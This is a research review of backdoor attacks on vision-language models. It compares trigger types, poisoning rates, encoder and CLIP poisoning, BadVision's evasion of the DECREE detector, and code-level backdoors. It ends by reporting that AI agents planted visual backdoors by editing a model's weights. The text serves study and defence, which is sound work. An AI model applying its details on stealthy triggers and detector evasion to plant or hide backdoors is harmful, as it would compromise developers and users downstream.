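The square was a patch of random noise that the researchers pasted at a different place in each image. The blended trigger was the Hello Kitty cartoon, laid over the whole image at 20 per cent opacity. It could change a pixel by up to 51 of its 255 brightness levels, which is far too strong for a micro-pattern trigger. The table gives the ASRs for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent.

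| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Refusal | Appended phrase | Jailbreak | Car becomes banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise square | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Blended cartoon | 1% | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| Rare word in the text | 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
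| Noise square | 5% | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 5% | 98.8 | 99.8 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 92.3 |
| Blended cartoon | 5% | 99.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 98.1 |

At the lower poisoning rate, the poisoned model gave jailbroken answers to 32.3 per cent of harmful requests with the square. This is below the original model's 35.6 per cent, so it does not count as a partial success. Without the square, the poisoned model's figure was 26.1 per cent, so the square added only about 6 percentage points.

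The car-to-banana backdoor is the least reliable overall, even with a rare word as the trigger. Its lower scores therefore have more to do with the difficulty of planting that response than with the image triggers.

The poor result for stripes probably just means that the models needed more examples, because at 5 per cent the same stripes worked for 98.8 per cent of refusals. That result contradicts the explanation in *BackdoorVLM*, which is that the models are robust to frequency-domain triggers.

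Qwen2.5-VL was harder to backdoor through images. At the lower rate, the square produced the refusal for 5.2 per cent of triggered images, and the blended cartoon did so for 64.3 per cent. The cartoon's ASR for the appended phrase was 29.9 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent on LLaVA-1.5. But the square did raise the ASR for jailbreaks, from 15.4 per cent without it to 37.2 per cent with it.

Small differences between these figures mean little. A second set of results for the square at 5 per cent, apparently from the same set-up on LLaVA-1.5, gives 99.3 per cent for refusals, 64.8 for the banana and 59.5 for the *Mona Lisa*. Two of these are 6 or 7 points below those in the table. This variation is far too small to explain the jump from zero to 99 per cent.

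### Why the poisoning rate matters so much

A simple calculation suggests why the square fails so completely at the lower rate. Suppose the model can't yet tell triggered images from clean ones, and a share ρ of the training examples has the planted response. If the model gives that response a probability *p* on every image, its average training error is

$$-\rho \log p - (1-\rho)\log(1-p)$$

If the model can't distinguish images with the trigger from those without it, its training loss is lowest when the probability it gives the refusal, *p*, equals the poisoning rate, ρ. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, it gives the refusal a probability of about 1 per cent on every image, so it never refuses if it always outputs the most likely answer.

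Learning to recognise the trigger would reduce this error to zero, so the most the model can gain is the error at *p* = ρ. That gain is about 0.06 at a rate of 1 per cent, 0.20 at 5 per cent and 0.69 at 50 per cent. Training therefore pushes the model towards the trigger more than three times as strongly at 5 per cent as at 1 per cent. The calculation treats a whole answer as a single choice, so it is only a rough guide.

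It does fit the jailbreak results. To teach the model to comply only when the trigger was present, the researchers also added harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The planted response therefore appeared in much more than 1 per cent of the examples with harmful requests, perhaps about half. A model that can't detect the square would comply with some harmful requests and refuse others, whether or not the square was there. The square's ASRs of 26.1 and 32.3 per cent fit this pattern. With the blended cartoon, which the model did detect, the ASR was zero without the trigger and 95.4 per cent with it.

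Longer training also helps the model learn the square. *BackdoorVLM* repeated the 1 per cent experiment with up to five passes through the data instead of two, and the square's ASR rose quickly within the first few. It improved mainly for behaviours that concern text, such as refusals. The square remained unreliable when the planted response required the model to misreport what was in the picture. Too many passes reduced clean utility.

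The benchmark increased the share and the number of poisoned examples together, so it can't show which matters more. The distinction is important for large datasets. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 to backdoor a face recogniser, although their triggers were much larger. An experiment that fixed the number of poisoned examples at 1,000 and varied the amount of clean data would help settle the question for VLMs.

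Which parts of the model the attacker can train affects the ASR much more for some responses than for others. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the square's ASR for refusals was at least 99 per cent whether the researchers trained only the language model, the language model and the projector, or the entire VLM. For the *Mona Lisa* response, the corresponding figures were 45.7, 59.5 and 98.4 per cent. A refusal needs only a signal that the trigger is present, whereas describing a different picture presumably requires a larger change in the encoder's output. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, didn't protect the model, and the square's ASR for refusals was still 99.5 per cent.

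### When the trigger has a text part as well

In a bimodal attack, the poisoned examples have a trigger in the image and another in the text, and the attacker may want the response only when both are present. The models in *BackdoorVLM* responded mostly to the text trigger. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained with the noise square and a rare word, the word alone produced the refusal every time, while the square alone never did.

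*BackdoorVLM* explains this by the greater weight that VLMs give to language. The training data also offer a reason. Every poisoned example contained both triggers and every clean example contained neither, so the word alone was enough to predict the response. Once the model has learned the word, there is almost nothing left to learn from the square. The error for a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to the token's score is

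$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial\,\text{score}} = -(1-p)$$

If the word raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.99, this gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.01. The word is also easier to learn from the start because it reaches the language model as the same vectors each time, while the square has to pass through a frozen encoder that wasn't trained to make it stand out.

To force the models to use both triggers, the researchers added examples that contained only one of them and kept the normal answer. The table shows how often the planted refusal then appeared, alongside the earlier results. VL-Trojan pairs a short string of letters with an optimised 30-pixel patch in the bottom right corner.

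| Model and triggers | One-trigger examples in training | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, word and noise square | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, word and noise square | Yes | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word and noise square | No | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
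| Qwen2.5-VL, word and noise square | Yes | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |

*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still has much more influence than the image, because the text-only rates remain higher than the image-only rates. This fairly describes the noise square on LLaVA-1.5, but not VL-Trojan, where adding the patch raised the ASR from 9.3 to 98.8 per cent. The model had clearly learned to detect the patch.

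These results also limit what can be concluded from the noise square's failure at a 1 per cent poisoning rate. VL-Trojan's patch was the same size as the square and was tested with the same model, poisoning rate and trained parts. Its optimised pattern and fixed position may have made it easier to learn. Yet Qwen2.5-VL also learned to use the plain noise square at random positions, although the square had almost no effect when it was the only trigger.

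The calculation above suggests an explanation. About half of the training examples that contained the word also had the square and the planted response, so the poisoning rate within that group was about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Detecting the square therefore reduced the training loss much more. Bimodal backdoors are also harder to test for, because someone who tries only images, or only suspicious words, could miss a backdoor that requires both.

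### Small squares that work

Lyu and colleagues got much better results with TrojVLM, their attack on BLIP-2. They trained only the Q-Former and poisoned 10 per cent of the examples. When a 20-pixel square appeared in the top left corner, the model inserted the planted sentence into 97.9 per cent of captions and 98.1 per cent of answers to visual questions. With a 5-pixel square, it still did so in 66.4 per cent of captions.

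The group's later attack, VLOOD, works without the original training data. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) combined 3,000 image-text pairs from another dataset with 3,000 poisoned copies, a poisoning rate of 50 per cent. The ASR on captions was 99.9 per cent with a 20-pixel square and 99.7 per cent with a 10-pixel one. It was still 99.9 per cent with only 1,000 poisoned copies.

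These figures have some independent support. Tran and Nguyen ran the two attacks for their own study and measured ASRs of 98.2 per cent for TrojVLM and 93.2 per cent for VLOOD.

The next table sets these results beside the failures, including the small triggers that *ProjLens* tested on LLaVA-1.5.

| Study | Model and trained parts | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Planted response | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
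| Lyu and colleagues, TrojVLM | BLIP-2, Q-Former | 20-pixel square, top left | 10% | Inserted sentence | 97.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues, TrojVLM | BLIP-2, Q-Former | 5-pixel square, top left | 10% | Inserted sentence | 66.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues, VLOOD | BLIP-2, Q-Former | 10-pixel square | 50% | Inserted phrase | 99.7% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5, projector and language model | 30-pixel noise square, random place | 1% | Appended phrase | 0.0% |
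| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5, projector and language model | 30-pixel noise square, random place | 5% | Appended phrase | 98.3% |
| *ProjLens* | LLaVA-1.5, projector | 14-pixel green square | 10% | Added phrase | 98.3% |
| *ProjLens* | LLaVA-1.5, projector | 7-pixel green square | 10% | Refusal | 1.5% |
| *ProjLens* | LLaVA-1.5, projector | 14-pixel area of noise | 10% | Refusal | 7.65% |

The poisoning rate can explain most of the difference between the results of TrojVLM and *BackdoorVLM*. The lowest rate Lyu and colleagues tried was 5 per cent, which gave an ASR of 97.3 per cent, and the square also worked on LLaVA-1.5 at that rate. None of these studies tested a small square on BLIP-2 at 1 per cent, so the results may not conflict.

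Trigger size is a less likely explanation. Lyu and colleagues say their 20-pixel square covers just under 0.8 per cent of the image, which implies an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The 30-pixel square in *BackdoorVLM* would cover the same share of LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input. But if *BackdoorVLM* pasted its square before resizing, the square would have shrunk to about 16 pixels on a photograph 640 pixels wide, and part of its noise would have averaged out.

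Random placement doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle by itself. In TrojVLM's tests, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, a square placed at random in each image achieved an attack success rate of 98.1 per cent for captions and 94.5 per cent for visual questions. At a rate of 1 per cent, though, a model has far fewer chances to learn that the pattern matters wherever it appears, and nobody has tested whether the square would have worked at that rate in a fixed corner.

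Lyu and colleagues report that TrojVLM also worked with faint patterns. They tried black, white and red squares and three strengths of noise, the weakest barely visible, and all six succeeded. One of the noise patterns had a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, the same as the small area of noise that failed in *ProjLens*. The two experiments had the same poisoning rate and trained only the connection between the encoder and the language model. They differed in the area of the noise (400 pixels in TrojVLM, on a smaller image, and 196 in *ProjLens*), the model, the planted response and the data.

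The type of connection may affect how reliably the model learns the trigger. BLIP-2's Q-Former uses attention to condense the whole image into 32 vectors, so training can teach it to detect the trigger and devote part of a vector to it. Lyu and colleagues found one vector whose attention covered the corner with the square. LLaVA-1.5's projector processes each of the 576 visual tokens separately, so it can't combine weak evidence from neighbouring tokens. To test this explanation, researchers would need to train both kinds of connection on the same data with the same trigger.

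Special training objectives are not necessary for a high ASR. When Lyu and colleagues removed the term that keeps TrojVLM's captions sensible, the ASR on captions was still 96.1 to 97.9 per cent for three kinds of planted text. The type of planted response doesn't explain the failure at 1 per cent either, since the square failed for both the refusal and the appended phrase. The effect of the training mixture remains untested. TrojVLM's captioning model was trained on one task with one prompt, "a photo of", whereas the *BackdoorVLM* models were trained on several tasks at once.

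A backdoor can also have a high ASR but be easy to notice because it activates on clean images. When Lyu and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on their half-poisoned data with the ordinary objective, the planted phrase appeared for 99.9 per cent of triggered images but also for 62.7 per cent of clean ones. To prevent this, VLOOD compares the model's outputs on clean images with those of the original model and adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training. With both changes, the phrase disappeared from clean captions and the ASR stayed at 99.9 per cent.

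Neither fix is enough alone. The comparison with the original model removed the false activations but also the backdoor, reducing the ASR to zero. Adjusting the balance stopped the false activations and kept the backdoor, but it made clean captions worse, scoring 104.0 on a standard caption measure compared with 115.0 for the full method. On visual questions, VLOOD still inserted the phrase for 2.1 per cent of clean images in one dataset and 0.7 per cent in another. A tester who runs enough ordinary images through the model might therefore find such a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

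### Triggers in the frequency spectrum

A square is easy to see once someone looks for it. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, tested a trigger that spreads over the whole picture instead. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attack keeps the phases, which carry most of the picture's structure, and mixes in some amplitudes from another fixed image. In the chosen frequency band,

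$$\tilde{A} = (1-\alpha)A_c + \alpha A_s$$

where *A*꜀ is the clean image's amplitude, *A*ₛ is the other image's and α is the strength of the mixture. The researchers poisoned 40 per cent of the training pairs and trained only the projector or adaptor. The planted text appeared in these shares of the outputs for triggered images:

| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
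|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

LLaVA has the lowest ASR on three of the four datasets and is the only one of the three models without a Q-Former. That fits the explanation above, although the models also use different language models. Prodhan and colleagues suggest that COCO's more varied images and captions make the trigger harder to learn.

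They call the trigger imperceptible, but its success depends heavily on its strength. They tested the trained models with triggers that differed only in strength. The pixel change below is the root-mean-square difference between the triggered and clean images, in brightness levels, calculated from the reported image-quality scores.

| Typical pixel change | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
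| About 6 levels | 24.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| About 10 levels | 89.6% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
| About 16 levels | 99.2% | 94.0% | 55.2% |
| About 22 levels | 99.2% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

The default setting corresponds to about 10 levels. A viewer may well miss a smooth change of that size without the original, but would often see it with both images side by side. At 6 levels, the backdoor failed most of the time. These models had learned the stronger trigger, so a model trained with the weaker one might do better.

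Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies, the broad light and dark areas of a picture. The ASR was between 50 and 56 per cent when only low frequencies were altered, and at most 4 per cent when only middle or high frequencies were. But photographs have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, so mixing that band changed pixels by about 9 levels, compared with little more than 1 level for the other two. The middle- and high-frequency triggers may have failed because they were so weak, and a fair test would give all three the same strength.

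The blurring results are also hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Blurring mostly preserves low frequencies, yet it cut LLaVA's ASR on Flickr8k from 98.4 to 8.5 per cent. InstructBLIP's ASR on the same dataset fell only to 75.9 per cent. JPEG compression lowered LLaVA's ASR less than blurring did, and it left ASRs between 51.6 and 64.0 per cent across the three models and two captioning datasets. Either the trained models also depend on finer detail, or blurring changes the encoder's output in ways that interfere with the backdoor.

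*FreqDoor* has two more serious gaps. It doesn't report how often the planted text appears on clean images, which matters when 40 per cent of the training pairs are poisoned, as VLOOD's 62.7 per cent shows. It also gives no score for an unpoisoned model fine-tuned on the same data, so readers can't judge the loss of clean utility. The figures for competing attacks are identical to those in the VLOOD paper, which suggests that Prodhan and colleagues copied them instead of running the attacks on their own set-up. The BLEU scores for caption quality also differ between the text and the results table. For example, BLIP-2's score on clean images is 0.1343 in one and 0.3416 in the other.

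### Responses that fit the picture

Most of these attacks plant a fixed piece of text, which a filter can often find. Tran and Nguyen adapted a filter that removes words that lower a sentence's probability under a language model. It cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2 to 1.8 per cent and VLOOD's from 93.2 to 2.9 per cent. Their own attack, Phantasia, avoids fixed text by making the model answer a hidden question. For example, when a user asks for a description of a photograph that contains the trigger, the model writes an advertising slogan about the scene. For visual questions, the hidden question was which colours are most prominent.

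The hidden question has to suit almost any picture. If it were "Which sport are the people playing?", the model would keep replying that nobody is playing a sport, and the repetition would reveal the backdoor. The answer also has to look like a reply to the user's question. When the hidden question needed a different form of answer, such as a few words where the user expected a full caption, another of the researchers' tests reliably detected the attack.

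Phantasia's trigger is faint random noise over the whole image. Tran and Nguyen chose it because cameras produce similar noise in poor light, so a triggered photograph looks natural. For the same reason, an ordinary photograph taken in poor light might also set off the backdoor.

For the BLIP model, Phantasia reports an "attack success rate" of 20.42 per cent on Flickr8k captions and 73.07 per cent on OK-VQA questions. These numbers measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer to the hidden question, not how often the attack works, so they can't be compared with TrojVLM's 97.9 per cent. The caption figure is probably so low because two good slogans for the same photograph can have hardly any words in common.

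Tran and Nguyen also measured whether the output followed the attacker's instruction. For captions, the score was 100 per cent for Phantasia and for all four older attacks they adapted to the same task. Phantasia uses a more elaborate training method, in which the model imitates a second model that has already learned to answer the hidden question. Since the simpler attacks also reached 100 per cent, that method evidently isn't needed to make the trigger work. It did bring the outputs closer to the reference answers, by up to about 4 points over the next best attack on each of BLIP's four datasets. As in VLOOD, half of the training examples were poisoned.

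A semantic trigger is something already in the scene, such as a particular object or an object's colour, rather than an added pattern. The encoder was trained to represent such features, so they should survive resizing and compression far better than a small square. They also occur naturally, so they are more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. Tran and Nguyen give as examples BadSem, which uses the colour of objects, and BadVLMDriver, which uses a physical object.

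Results can depend heavily on how researchers adapt an attack, as Shadowcast shows. It slightly alters training images so that a model confuses one concept with another. *BackdoorVLM* reports an ASR of zero, but its test tried to make the model mistake cars for bananas, and the original method was meant for related concepts. In the TrojVLM comparisons, a version of Shadowcast reached an ASR of 100 per cent on Flickr8k but almost destroyed the rest of the caption. The two tests adapted the attack differently, so neither figure is a good measure of the original.

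### Unfamiliar images and real scenes

An attacker rarely knows which images and questions a model will receive, so a useful trigger has to work outside its training data. VLOOD tests this most clearly among the small-square attacks, because Lyu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another. The ASR was at least 99.7 per cent on three captioning datasets, 98.3 per cent on VQAv2 and 97.7 per cent on OK-VQA. These datasets all consist mainly of everyday photographs, so the change in images was fairly mild, and the results don't show whether the square would still work on drawings, medical scans or screenshots.

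False activations may be the larger problem for an attacker who lacks the original data. In the same experiments, a plain BadNets square had an ASR of 99.2 per cent on COCO, but the planted phrase also appeared for 32.8 per cent of clean images. In TrojVLM's visual question answering tests, where the attacker had the original training data, BadNets produced no false activations. The VLOOD experiments also used a much higher poisoning rate, so the unfamiliar data may explain only part of the difference.

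Researchers have studied changes in the prompt less. TrojVLM and VLOOD used nearly the same prompt format in training and testing. *BackdoorVLM* used GPT-4o to write varied questions about the test images, and the blended cartoon still produced the refusal for 97.3 per cent of them. The noise square did the same at the higher poisoning rate. A backdoor can therefore still work when the wording of the prompt changes, at least if the fine-tuning data were also varied.

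In a 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues studied changes of domain and designed triggers that should transfer better. Their attack, MABA, combines marks around words in the prompt with a pattern in the important parts of the image. *BackdoorVLM* tested a simplified version on LLaVA-1.5 and measured an ASR of 100 per cent for refusals. The text marks alone also produced 100 per cent, while the image pattern alone produced 0 per cent. A high success rate for a combined attack like this is therefore not evidence that the image trigger transfers, unless the researchers also test the image without the text.

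Physical scenes are a harder test because a trigger's size, angle, sharpness and lighting vary between camera images. BadVLMDriver targets VLMs that make driving decisions and uses an everyday object as its trigger. According to *BackdoorVLM*, the attacker poisons the data used to train the language model and the projector, and the planted response changes what the car does. A whole object makes sense as the trigger because the encoder can recognise it from many distances and angles.

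The small squares in TrojVLM, VLOOD and *BackdoorVLM* were all digital. TrojVLM's success at random positions is encouraging for an attacker who wants to put a printed square in a real scene, but distance would be a problem. A square 20 pixels wide in one photograph is 10 pixels wide in one taken from twice as far away. TrojVLM's ASR on captions was 83.1 per cent for 10-pixel squares, but the model had apparently trained on squares of that size. A model trained only on the larger square might respond to the smaller one much less often.

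## Can a trigger be planted in the vision encoder or directly in the weights?

Yes, researchers have done both. A VLM built on an altered vision encoder can inherit a backdoor even if all of its own training data are clean. Researchers have also planted backdoors in finished models without any training, by changing the models' code or weights. The reported attack success rates are often above 98 per cent. However, the attack on model code is triggered by a word in the text, not a pattern in the image.

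### One encoder in many models

Training a good vision encoder is expensive (CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs), so most VLM developers download a finished one. Many then freeze it to preserve its performance. Among open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 freezes its CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4 freezes its EVA encoder. Freezing protects the encoder from poisoned fine-tuning data, but it also preserves any backdoor already in it.

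In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) point out that one altered encoder could pass its backdoor to every VLM built on it. The attacker would need no access to those models or their training data. But developers would have to download the altered copy, because uploading it elsewhere doesn't change the encoder OpenAI publishes.

### Poisoning CLIP's training data

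CLIP's training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between the vectors for image *i* and caption *j*. The training error for the images is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of two others. If τ is 0.05, the fraction for the correct caption is about 96 per cent. Contrastive training pushes this fraction towards 100 per cent by moving matching vectors together and the others apart.

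Contrastive training treats every caption as correct, and nobody reviews the hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs collected from the web. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, exploited this by adding pictures with a small checkerboard patch and captions about an unrelated class. Training can match such a pair by moving either the image's vector or the caption's, but the image encoder gets a backdoor only if the image's vector moves. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions for the same class, which made it easier for training to move the image vectors.

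Poisoning 300 of the 3 million image-caption pairs in a public dataset, or 0.01 per cent, planted a backdoor in CLIP. When an image contained the trigger patch, CLIP chose the planted label about half the time in zero-shot classification, which compares images with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Two images with the patch typically had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images, so the encoder had learned to give images with the patch similar representations.

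A separate attack, which has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor, used three poisoned pairs to get one particular image misclassified 40 per cent of the time. On a larger dataset of 15 million pairs, poisoning the same share (15 pairs) succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to predict how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need among CLIP's 400 million, where 0.01 per cent would be 40,000.

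These results don't transfer directly to VLMs. The image encoder was a ResNet-50 rather than a vision transformer, and Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail when they trained a new classifier on the same image vectors. A VLM's projector is also a new network trained on the encoder's output, so a high zero-shot ASR doesn't guarantee that the VLM will respond to the trigger.

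The later paper *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports that the same poisoning method works with blended pictures, warping and correctly labelled images. It proposes fine-tuning on clean pairs to weaken the backdoor. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) instead proposes preventing the backdoor during the original training.

### The two BadCLIP attacks

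Two attacks presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024 are called *BadCLIP*. Liang, Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to evade detection and survive clean fine-tuning. They optimised a trigger that already resembles the target class in CLIP's feature space, so poisoning has to change the encoder only slightly. Clean fine-tuning also does less to undo the backdoor, because triggered images have similar features to real pictures of that class. They report that the attack's ASR against fine-tuning defences was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks. As with VL-Trojan, part of the effect may come from the optimised trigger itself.

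The other *BadCLIP*, by Bai, Gao and colleagues, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It targets prompt learning, in which a developer adapts CLIP to a task by training part of the text prompt. The backdoor is in a small network that generates this part of the prompt for each image. Across 11 datasets, the ASR averaged 99.5 per cent for classes used in training and 99.0 per cent for new ones.

Clean accuracy was usually close to that of ordinary prompt learning, but on pet breeds left out of training it was 84.0 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best ordinary method. LLaVA-1.5 takes only the image encoder from CLIP, so it would not inherit this backdoor.

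Both attacks mainly aim to make CLIP misclassify images. Controlling a VLM's description of an image is harder because the language model receives much more information about it. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 vectors containing 589,824 numbers in total, whereas CLIP matches an image to a caption using a single vector, which has 512 numbers in some versions.

Liu and Zhang tested whether older poisoning methods could make triggered images resemble one chosen picture. On a smaller CLIP encoder, the average similarity to that picture was 0.120 before poisoning. It rose only to 0.126 with Carlini and Terzis's method and 0.127 with Liang and colleagues' method. The older attacks may still work for their intended purpose, which is to produce a class, but a VLM attack needs more precise control of the encoder.

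### Making every triggered image look like one picture

Liu and Zhang's own attack, BadVision, retrains the encoder itself. Let *f*⁰ be the original encoder and *f*′ the altered one. For any image *x*, a trigger Δ and a target image *x*\*, the attack aims for

$$f'(x \oplus \Delta) \approx f^{0}(x^{*}), \qquad f'(x) \approx f^{0}(x)$$

where ⊕ means adding the trigger to the image. These are the two conditions for a backdoor given earlier, but they apply to the encoder's features instead of the final answer. When the trigger is present, the language model receives features like those of the target image and describes that image in its own words. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a parked bus as a painting that might be the *Mona Lisa*. As with Phantasia, a filter for fixed text would not help, and the model can also answer follow-up questions about the false picture.

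The trigger was faint noise over the whole image that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The researchers compared BadVision with BadEncoder, an older attack, and with optimised noise of the same maximum strength on an unaltered encoder. They counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target image. The similarities below are averages over five datasets, and the ASRs are ranges.

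| Encoder and VLM | Method | Similarity of triggered images to target | Similarity of clean images to original features | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | Optimised noise, encoder unaltered | 0.56 | – | 10–53% |
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0–4% |
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% |
| EVA in MiniGPT-4 | Optimised noise, encoder unaltered | 0.54 | – | 0–3% |
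| EVA in MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.87 | 99–100% |
| EVA in MiniGPT-4 | BadVision | 0.76 | 0.87 | 98–99% |

Testing the noise on the unaltered encoder serves as a control. With LLaVA-1.5, it succeeded about a quarter of the time on average, so the optimised pattern alone could account for some of BadVision's effect there. With MiniGPT-4, it almost never succeeded, so nearly all of the effect comes from the change to the encoder. BadVision's near-perfect results may also depend on the set-up, since *BackdoorVLM* measured an attack success rate of only 52.7 per cent for it.

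Without the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 answered visual questions almost as well as before, scoring 78.4 on one benchmark, against 78.5 for the original. Captioning declined more, with the COCO score falling from 91.2 to 86.6. Liu and Zhang report an average loss of 1.4 points over eight benchmarks, but their detailed results show a loss of about 1.8, mostly from the three captioning tests. A developer who compared only question-answering scores could easily miss the change.

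With the trigger, the COCO caption score fell to 1.6. Accuracy on visual questions was still about 35 per cent, but more than a third of the questions had only two possible answers. The model scored 54 per cent on those, about as well as guessing. It scored 14.7 per cent on open-ended questions.

The backdoor also worked in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B without further training, with an ASR that was again 100 per cent and no false activations. This supports the supply-chain concern, although both models belong to the same family and use the same kind of encoder. Other VLMs built on that encoder would probably respond to the trigger too, because their projectors learn to interpret the features of ordinary images and BadVision imitates those features.

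Fine-tuning the encoder doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. In the supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, the researchers trained the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the ASR was still about 94 per cent. They acknowledge that the ordinary processing images undergo as they spread online may destroy the trigger, and they leave this problem unsolved. Resizing or compressing the triggered images before testing would show how serious it is.

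### Why class-based detectors do not apply

Many older detectors assume that the model is a classifier. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

A vision encoder produces feature vectors, so a tester has no list of classes to try as targets. BadVision's target can be any picture, and the tester can't try them all. Even if the tester trained a classifier on top of the encoder, the target picture might not belong to any of its classes.

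DECREE detects backdoors in encoders and doesn't need classes. It searches for a small pattern that makes the features of many different images nearly identical, then computes a score from the pattern's size. A score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. DECREE detected BadEncoder in both CLIP and EVA but missed BadVision. BadVision's score was 0.220 on CLIP, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223, and 0.498 on EVA.

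BadVision evaded the detector DECREE because Liu and Zhang trained the encoder to ignore the kind of patterns DECREE finds. An attacker who knows the test can therefore defeat it, but a different search, such as one that starts from a suspected target picture, might still find the backdoor.

### Backdoors in model code

Some models need their own program code to run, which users download along with the weights, and that code can contain a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added code that checks the input for a trigger word and, if it is present, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Karayalçin and colleagues used the same activation steering to study backdoors, but here it is part of the model. This kind of architectural backdoor needs no poisoned data.

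A planted refusal had an ASR of 100 per cent on Qwen3-VL-8B, and of 98.7 and 99.8 per cent on two datasets with LLaVA-1.5-7B. A second version made both models call harmful images harmless every time. The trigger in both experiments was the word "image", which is common in questions to a VLM. Someone who asked "What is in this image?" would activate the backdoor by accident, so the unchanged accuracy on questions without the trigger is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would stay hidden. An attacker would presumably choose a rarer trigger.

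Briglia and colleagues did not test a visual trigger, but code could in principle check an image as well as a text. A search for backdoors in the weights alone could miss this code, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the check because the check has no trainable weights.

They also asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to review clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. The backdoored files differed from the originals by about 1 to 1.5 per cent. The reviewers first chose the version they preferred, without knowing that any file might be malicious. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file, ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

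The reviewers had only five minutes, and the researchers treat the study as qualitative evidence. However, they made the search easier by giving reviewers only the relevant files. A security team with a trusted original could automatically compare it with the download and see every changed line. For a standard model such as LLaVA-1.5, users can avoid the problem by loading the weights with code from the official library and refusing to run code supplied with the download.

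Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that monitors how activations change from layer to layer. It learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags deviations from it. On Qwen3-VL it caught all 500 triggered prompts and falsely flagged 2.6 per cent of clean ones. On BLIP it caught 92.4 per cent of triggered prompts and falsely flagged 9.9 per cent of clean ones.

Even at the lower false-alarm rate, the detector could be a burden in daily use. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, it would raise about 26 false alarms for each correct one. A follow-up analysis would give reviewers some help, since it identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases. The researchers warn that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the steering over several layers.

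### AI agents that edit weights

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents could plant visual backdoors by editing a VLM's weights directly, without training it. The agents ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each trigger was a faint pattern that changed pixels by at most 4 brightness levels.

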